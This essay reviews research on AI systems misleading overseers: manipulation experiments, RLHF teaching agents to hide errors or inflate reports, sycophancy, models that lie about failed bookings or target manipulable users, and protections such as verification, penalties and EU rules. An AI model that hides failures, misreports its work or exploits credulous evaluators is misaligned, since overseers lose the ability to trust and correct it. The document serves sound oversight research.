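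The harm is clearer in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 233 people. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In financial scenarios, about 60 percent of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with an AI that had a hidden objective. The paper gives both 28 and 36 percent as the figure for a neutral AI. People switched to the best option in 32 percent of cases after talking to the neutral AI, compared with about 5 percent for the AIs with hidden objectives. People who talked to the AIs with hidden objectives therefore missed out on useful advice as well as receiving bad advice, as in the Confidence Game. The scenarios were hypothetical, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

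Adding a list of psychological tactics to the AI's instructions did not make it more effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. Counting suspicious statements in an AI's reports may therefore be a poor way to estimate how much harm the reports do.

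*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) likewise found that automated measures of manipulation did not track belief change in 1,035 conversations about everyday problems. Language models asked to predict the change directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. An AI with this ability could start to identify credulous people, and in theory knowing who is credulous can benefit it more than credulity itself.

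### When people know what the AI wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, varied what people knew about an AI's aim while keeping the AI the same, which helps separate credulity from ignorance of the conflict of interest. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to do so.

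Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one about concealment.

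People discount advice when they learn the adviser's aim, so some of the deference in experiments on automation bias probably comes from not knowing about the conflict of interest rather than from credulity. Half the effect remained after participants were told the aim, but a strategic person can also learn from facts presented by a biased source, so this doesn't mean that half the participants were credulous. Participants who weren't told the aim still knew that a campaign promoting the policy had contacted them, so some may already have been suspicious.

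The warning in the book experiment removed only about a sixth of the effect of active persuasion, possibly because participants read that some books would be promoted, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's actual instructions. The stakes may also matter. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could reduce what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, compared with products recommended by humans.

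### Conflicts that no prompt mentions

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the AI's incentive or aim into its prompt. The results show what models can do and how people respond, but an AI that follows an instruction to promote a book isn't necessarily pursuing an interest of its own. Such instructions can also be easy to override. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that their operators had steered towards sponsored products. A short request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

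An AI system may also have a conflict of interest without being instructed to favour anyone. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably AI systems treated news stories about their own developers and about other companies, and found that some systems downplayed their developers' controversies. Overseers can't detect this bias by reading the prompt, and rewording a request may not remove it.

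## Does training on human judgement teach AI to exploit evaluators' errors?

An AI can learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes even if no prompt states its incentives and it never reasons about the overseer. If developers train it to produce whatever people approve of, and people approve of some false reports, training will tend to make those reports more common. The AI only has to try many kinds of answer and repeat the ones that get high ratings.

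In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers usually train a reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. In the communication game, the evaluator is the receiver and their rating is the action y. Since the AI always does better with a higher rating, the evaluator's credulity benefits it without any threshold.

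A strategic evaluator would notice which claims the AI had learned to inflate and start to discount them. A reward model can't do this, because it applies judgements that people made about earlier outputs. Until developers collect new ratings, it follows a fixed rule, as a credulous overseer does.

### What evaluators can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI did, such as a log file. Given unlimited comparisons from these evaluators, ordinary RLHF selects the behavior that looks best to them on average, even if another behavior has a higher average true value.

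The evaluator can make two kinds of error. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate outcomes, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues compare the behavior that RLHF selects with the behavior that is truly best. The AI shows *deceptive inflation* if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher than they would be under the best behavior. It shows *overjustification* if both E⁻ and J are lower, meaning it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example of this is a PhD student who spends all of a one-hour meeting proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to plan next steps.

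Their main theorem is that if RLHF selects a behavior that isn't truly best, and the best behavior doesn't also maximise J_obs, the AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because the selected behavior has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, which is only possible if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the evaluation error must grow by at least as much as the true value falls.

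The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also doesn't establish how often RLHF goes wrong, because evaluators can make many errors without changing which behavior looks best.

### Hiding a failed installation

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics hardware. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth a further r less, because the evaluator dislikes having errors hidden from them.

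If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The table uses r = 1 and a 50 percent chance that the installation succeeds.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value if h = 50% | Apparent value if h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
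| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At h = 50 percent, RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. Hiding looks better to the evaluator than openness whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent here. An evaluator can therefore think a silent log probably hides a failure and still reward the agent for hiding it, because a silent log looks better than a certain failure.

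A strategic evaluator would realise that the trained agent always tries to install CUDA, so a silent log must mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues confirm that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

More suspicion solves the problem in the table but can cause another. If CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, the best choice is to stop, which is worth 1, while an open attempt is worth −2.5. But an evaluator with h = 90 percent sees stopping as a probable cover-up and values it at −4.4. RLHF then teaches the agent overjustification, which here means attempting the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding anything. An evaluator with h below 83 percent would instead teach it to try the installation and hide the failure. When the chance of success is below one third, no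 level of suspicion leads to the right behavior.

An evaluator can also go wrong by trusting silence. In a second example, the default log records an error if the NumPy code library fails to install, but records nothing if it succeeds. The agent can prove success by producing a long log, which the evaluator doesn't want to read. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1. An evaluator who reads silence as success with more than 30 percent confidence then makes an error of omission, and the agent learns to rely on that error and skip the installation. A less trusting evaluator teaches the agent to produce the long log.

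Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with an artificial evaluator, and the agents changed their behavior almost exactly where the theory predicted. The simulated agents could affect the log only through their actions. A real AI system can also add its own comments, which would give it more ways to mislead.

### Working back from what evaluators believed

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could interpret the evaluator's feedback correctly. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval taught the system to put the hand there. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such approval as approval of the grasp that evaluators thought they saw.

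In their theory, a person values an outcome by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball" or "the code has a security hole". Each feature has a weight:

true value = sum of (actual strength of feature × weight)

evaluator's rating = sum of (believed strength of feature × weight)

The weights are the same in both equations, so developers who know the ratings and what the evaluator believed in each case can solve the second equation for the weights and use them in the first. A hand that only hovers in front of the ball then gets no credit for grasping it.

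This requires the evaluator to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. If they never notice security holes, their ratings contain no information about how bad security holes are. More precisely, it is enough for the features of every possible outcome to be a weighted combination of features the evaluator has believed in. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings leave no uncertainty about true values.

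Completeness can fail even when developers model the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's feedback can't show how they value each kind of success. RLHF could still infer a preference for suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware version of RLHF in four simulated cases where the ordinary version failed. It found the best behavior in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

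Nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes about a long task, and Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended work by agents. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model instead. One copy of the model would process the full record of what happened, and a second would process only what the evaluator saw. The second copy would also have to share the evaluator's blind spots, which developers might achieve by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version. Developers would then fit the weights to the second copy and apply them to the first.

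Lang and Forré call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the plan, and they report no experiments. The imitation also seems hard to verify, since a model can answer like a typical evaluator while internally representing what the evaluator missed.

### A disputed experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that RLHF can teach models to fool real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

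The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems per task. For the first task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could refer to the story. For the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

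The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One imitated judgements of answers and arguments about such stories, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
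|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and made fewer obvious mistakes in their reasoning. They also wrote tangled programs that failed many of the official tests but passed every test the students thought of.

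The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so in the inspection game the change corresponds to a fall in d, the chance that a check exposes a fault, rather than in c, the chance of a check. A fall in d can be enough to make errors benefit the AI. If the AI loses as much from an exposed error as it gains from an accepted one, errors benefit it on average when people catch fewer than half of them. For the story questions, people caught 59 and 53 percent of wrong answers before the model was trained, and 35 and 30 percent afterwards.

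Wen and colleagues presented these results as a product of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had planned to build on the study, but the models they trained chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

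The cause was in the code, which cut each story to its first few hundred words, although the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories as not containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive arguments. In the programming task, the code also cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

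Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original study, it went from about 52 to 50 percent.

A further run complicates their explanation. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the story text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, didn't return. In their summary, they attribute all of the original reward hacking to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or the lack of reasoning also contributed. Their definition also excludes a model that becomes more persuasive without becoming less accurate, though such a model might still fool more people.

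Only a new human study could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice, and that the human judges in the earlier work it followed had other help in working out who was right.

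Despite the criticism, Wen and colleagues did find that people who had the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the experiment seems to show what happens when the training signal contains almost no information about whether answers are correct, an extreme version of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analyse. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

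Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this incentive has already affected commercial AI systems, though the feedback came from users rather than paid evaluators.

### Rewards for agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the most familiar result of this incentive. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human evaluators in one of Anthropic's datasets tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

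Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30 percent of its answers, and that these answers have twice the average weight of answers that correct the user. After training, the share that agrees is

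(0.3 × 2)/(0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 46 percent

If the model had agreed 1 percent of the time at first, the same weights would raise this to only 2 percent. This kind of training amplifies misreporting that already occurs and has little effect on a model that almost never misreports. Stronger training gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards, so a few extremely persuasive false answers can outweigh the true ones even when a reward model scores true answers higher on average.

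Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in weights to biases in the evaluators' comparisons. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and differences in reward shifted behaviour in every set-up.

A model can give a false impression without making a false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On one of the study's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and statements that are true but give a false impression.

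### Finding the users who can be misled

Companies can collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from users at no cost, which makes this feedback attractive for training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such ratings from simulated users. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues.)

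In one set-up, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. This is misreporting in the strict sense, since the model had the error message. It did this without being prompted to, and it didn't need to work out how users would react, because training had already reinforced the answers they liked.

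The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The researchers also tried mixing in standard safety data. In a set-up where users asked for therapy-style advice, this made little difference to harmful behavior, even when the safety data made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

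The study found that models learn to treat manipulable users differently even when such users are rare. In the therapy set-up, manipulable users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful wishes, such as a desire to use drugs, and the model could recognise these users from descriptions of their characters. Even when only 2 percent of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice.

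A simple calculation shows why so few susceptible users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful advice raises their ratings by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 1. Giving it to everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to susceptible users would raise the average by 0.02. The gain is small, but other users' ratings don't fall, so training favours this at any α above zero. The model therefore learned to recognise credulous users, although nobody intended it to.

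A reader could not have relied on the model's written reasoning for a warning. In it, the model often showed a willingness to manipulate users, but almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues suggest that training distorts the reasoning to fit whatever behaviour is rewarded.

Language models produced the ratings, and no real users took part. The researchers gave the susceptible users traits that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than real people might be. The targeting still emerged in a version without this hint. Harmful behavior also increased after the same training in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one about three times as large. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show whether manipulation would get worse.

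A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on evaluators in general. It has more information about a user, from the current conversation and perhaps a memory of earlier ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours training models on individual preferences, but acknowledges that a model that has information about a person's biases and emotional weaknesses could tailor its persuasion to them.

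Targeting is also hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Akbulut and colleagues have since tested manipulation directly, in conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. But if such a test reports only the average effect, it could still miss a model that misleads just 2 percent of users.

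## What protects overseers who trust too much or check too little?

A company can try to protect its overseers by making them less credulous, reducing the AI's bias, penalizing the AI for false reports, or making its claims easier to check. If the AI adapts its reports to the people who read them, it will also adapt to these protections. A measure that helps every person who receives it can therefore leave overseers worse off as a group.

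### Warnings and training

Most companies would probably start with warnings, which are cheap. The evidence that they work is mixed. A warning about sponsored books made little difference in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence by showing people its instructions. A general warning may achieve little because people still don't know how much to discount what they read.

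Suppose a company trains people well enough that they do subtract the right amount. Half its overseers are credulous at first, the bias is 0.1, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. The course turns half of the credulous overseers into strategic ones, so α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The AI learns this and doubles its inflation from 0.2 to 0.4. The formulas of Ottaviani and Squintani then give these expected losses:

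| Overseer | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic all along | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Credulous, then trained | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Credulous throughout | 0.035 | 0.117 |
| Average | 0.018 | 0.033 |

Every overseer who takes the course gains, but the average loss nearly doubles. Most of the increase is borne by those who remain credulous, because the AI now exaggerates more to them. Training everybody wouldn't restore the original average, since the average loss is 0.031 when all overseers are strategic.

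Overseers who were already strategic are worse off because reports now contain less information. With fewer credulous overseers to restrain it, the AI exaggerates more and its reports reach the top of the scale at a lower state, so strategic overseers learn the exact state only up to 0.60 instead of 0.76.

This result probably shouldn't do much to discourage a company from training its staff, because it depends on several conditions that may not hold. The most doubtful is that the AI responds to the change by exaggerating more. If the model kept adding 0.2, halving the share of credulous overseers would roughly halve the average loss. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly added only their bias. A later model could still adapt if developers trained it on ratings from the newly sceptical overseers.

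The loss of information also depends on the scale having a top. The model of Kartik and colleagues has no top, so training would lose no information as long as some credulous overseers remained, though those overseers would still face more inflation.

This protection also requires that the AI dislike getting too much autonomy. If it always wants more, credulous overseers don't restrain it, and the same training course reduces the average loss from 0.21 to 0.15. Finally, the AI and the overseers must play this particular equilibrium. In the alternative where the AI says only "0.15" or "0.65", credulous and strategic overseers respond identically, so training changes nothing.

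Ottaviani and Squintani argue that their model fits laboratory evidence such as Cai and Wang's. But Cai and Wang varied the sender's bias, not the share of credulous receivers, so their experiment doesn't test what training would do.

### Reducing the bias

Reducing the AI's bias has no such side effect in this model. If b falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while α stays at 0.5, overseers learn the exact state for states up to 0.88 instead of 0.76. A credulous overseer's loss falls from 0.035 to 0.009, and a strategic overseer's loss falls to an eighth of what it was.

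A smaller bias can also make up for the harm that training does to overseers who don't receive it. The AI adds b/α to most of its reports, so halving both b and α doesn't change how much it inflates them. With b = 0.05 and α = 0.25, an untrained overseer loses 0.035, the same as before either change, and everyone else does better.

Ottaviani and Squintani suggest cutting the links between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them, for example by setting up independent bodies of experts. A developer could similarly have the agent's work reported on by a separate model that gains nothing from the agent's autonomy. That would help only if the second model were indifferent, and a developer can't easily measure either model's bias.

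An overseer who can't reduce the bias can still limit its effect by capping the amount granted. Ottaviani and Squintani cite Holmström's result that the best rule an overseer could commit to in advance is to grant whatever the AI asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b. At b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9, and the overseer's expected loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.0093 for a credulous overseer with no cap.

The saving is small because this AI rarely asks for far too much. Against an AI that always benefits from getting more, the same cap would reduce a credulous overseer's loss from 0.33 to 0.24, and a lower cap would reduce it further. Caps don't require the overseer to detect false reports, but they also hold back an AI whose work deserves more.

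### Making false reports costly

A developer may also be able to penalise the AI for exaggerating. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which every overseer is strategic, the state can be any number from 0 upwards, and the AI receives a penalty of k(m − x)² for reporting m when the state is x. A larger k means a heavier penalty for the same exaggeration.

Write v for the inflation, m − x, and v′ for the rate at which it grows as the state rises. By exaggerating slightly more, the AI could move the overseer's inference towards x + b, but it would also pay for a bigger lie. The gain and the cost balance when

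(1 + v′)v = b/k

Inflation, v, starts at zero in the lowest state. While v is below b/k, v′ must be positive, so inflation keeps growing. At b/k, v′ would be zero, so inflation approaches that limit but never reaches it. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. The AI adds 0.10 when its work merits 0.04, 0.18 when it merits 0.28, and 0.19 when it merits 0.41.

The overseer subtracts all of this, so the AI pays for exaggerations that fool nobody.

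Credulous overseers benefit more from a lying cost, since they act on the inflated figure. Adding the cost to the earlier model of a single overseer who may be credulous, on a scale with no top or bottom, gives inflation of

b/(α + k)

The penalty thus restrains the AI as credulous overseers do, without requiring anyone to be misled. If a training course reduces α from 0.5 to 0.25, a penalty with k = 0.25 keeps inflation at 0.2 instead of letting it rise to 0.4. When only one overseer in ten is credulous, a penalty with k = 0.4 reduces inflation from 1.0 to 0.2 and each credulous overseer's loss from 1.0 to 0.04. This is a good reason to introduce training and penalties together.

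*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies strategic receivers on a bounded scale and finds that the highest states share the same top reports however heavy the cost of lying, while lower states remain distinguishable. As the cost becomes very heavy, reports approach the truth, and as it becomes very light, extremely inflated reports cover much of the scale.

Kartik lists three sources of lying costs: random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying information, and people's dislike of lying. A developer could imitate the audits. For example, it could establish the true quality of the work behind one report in 20 and give the AI a penalty of 10(m − x)² each time, so the expected penalty would be 0.5(m − x)², or k = 0.5. But this penalty would barely discourage small exaggerations, because it grows with the square of the lie. The fixed penalty in the inspection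 game made every lie unprofitable once overseers checked more than a quarter of reports.

Penalties also work only on what auditors can recognise. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of a model's training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. An AI penalised for false statements has a similar reason to mislead in other ways, such as leaving things out.

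### From fabrication to omission

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, observed this shift in a game between language models. The sender described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver estimated 12 or 24 of its attributes. Tools could check half of the attributes, but the receiver could make only two to eight checks, depending on the version. The sender gained from accurate estimates of some attributes and from high estimates of others. It lost some payoff for each claim it made, and gained nothing from persuasion if a fully reliable check contradicted any of them.

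The researchers then changed how much the receiver could verify, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic verification and least accurate with no verification.

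The receiver also grew more suspicious as claims became harder to verify. It rejected more true claims and assumed worse values for attributes the sender hadn't mentioned. This suspicion is an understandable response to unreliable reports, but it leads the receiver to discard good information as well as bad.

This comparison covers only one pair of models and no people. The version without checks also removed the sender's cost of making claims, so some of the extra falsehoods may have come from the sender making more claims. But the main game showed a similar pattern. In the version with 12 attributes, GPT-5 mini's score for misstating facts was 0.04 on attributes that tools could check and 0.21 on those they couldn't.

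Whether full verifiability protects a credulous overseer depends on how that person interprets omissions. Gemini 3 Flash, which left out the most as a sender, made receivers more pessimistic and persuaded them less. Human receivers may be more forgiving, since buyers in the 1989 experiment overpaid for objects whose value the seller had concealed. A company could reduce this risk by giving the AI a fixed list of questions to answer, so that any omission is easy to see. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a related convention, under which an agent that reports a finished task must name what it did not verify. Lumbroso points out that someone still has to check that statement.

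Receivers can also check too much. GPT-4.1 mini estimated the attributes about as accurately as the other models, but it spent so much on checks in the smaller version that its average payoff was negative. Mahmud and colleagues later gave Grok, in the receiver's role, a spending limit and a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked. In the version with 24 attributes, its checking costs fell by 19 percent and its payoff rose by 6 percent, with no loss of accuracy. With 12 attributes, its payoff rose by less than 1 percent. Similar training might help human overseers learn which claims to check without making them more suspicious of everything.

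### Changing what the overseer sees

Some designs try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three with 199 participants: making people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, making them wait for it, and making them ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

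The low ratings matter because users often choose how they work with AI. Many experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent already let it approve all its own actions. If a company leaves protective designs optional, the people who most need them may well turn them off.

Deciding first is also an incomplete protection. The pathologists and West Point cadets had all given their own answers before they saw the AI's, and some still abandoned correct ones. If an overseer forms an estimate and then always moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the AI's report, an AI that knows this rule can exaggerate more to compensate. For long tasks, deciding first may defeat the purpose of delegation, because an engineer can't independently judge how a program should work without doing much of the work.

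Showing the AI's uncertainty takes much less effort from the overseer. If the figures are honest and well calibrated, people can use them to decide which answers to check. But an AI that gains from being trusted can distort its stated confidence too. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the model's confidence was about half as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones when the model earned fees for being relied on. Uncertainty displays therefore seem better suited to catching honest mistakes than strategic misreporting, unless the estimate comes from a source with no stake in the answer.

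Explanations have a similar weakness. Lumbroso reviews experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues later found that showing people comparable examples improved their decisions, while showing them how much each factor contributed to the AI's recommendation did not. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice.

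Easier checks also help in theory. In the inspection game, halving the effort of a check would reduce the share of failures that the AI lies about from 27 to 13 percent and roughly halve the overseer's expected loss.

The evidence on human checking is less encouraging. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed most of the errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules, even with the source table on the same screen. Showing people the source makes checking quicker, but they must also know what to look for. Checking each claim in a separate step may help. It did when Liu and Gao asked a language model to check assurances one at a time, but nobody has shown that it would help human overseers as much.

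### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to make it possible for human overseers to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

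These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard so far, on quality management. The coding agent in the running example would probably not count as high-risk.

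Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. It requires the provider of an AI system to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. They doubt that the provider is the right party to hold this duty, because the organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers and sets their working conditions, which also affect the bias. The Act does require that organisation to appoint competent people. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on an AI often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

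Awareness of automation bias may also offer limited protection. An employee who bears little of the harm from a missed failure may know about the bias and still have no reason to check. Article 14 concerns overseers' awareness of their own tendency to rely on the system, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants became harder to persuade when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do. A requirement to disclose what a system was trained or instructed to achieve might therefore protect people better, at least where the developer knows this.

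Green (2021) makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. These policies may therefore do harm by legitimising faulty algorithms and creating a false sense of security. Vendors and agencies can also blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

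A rule that requires only approval can legitimise rubber-stamping because, as Lumbroso notes, a person who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would have met such a requirement.

Green would shift the burden from overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both. For AI agents, a company could produce some of this evidence by planting false reports among the agents' real ones and publishing how many its overseers catch.
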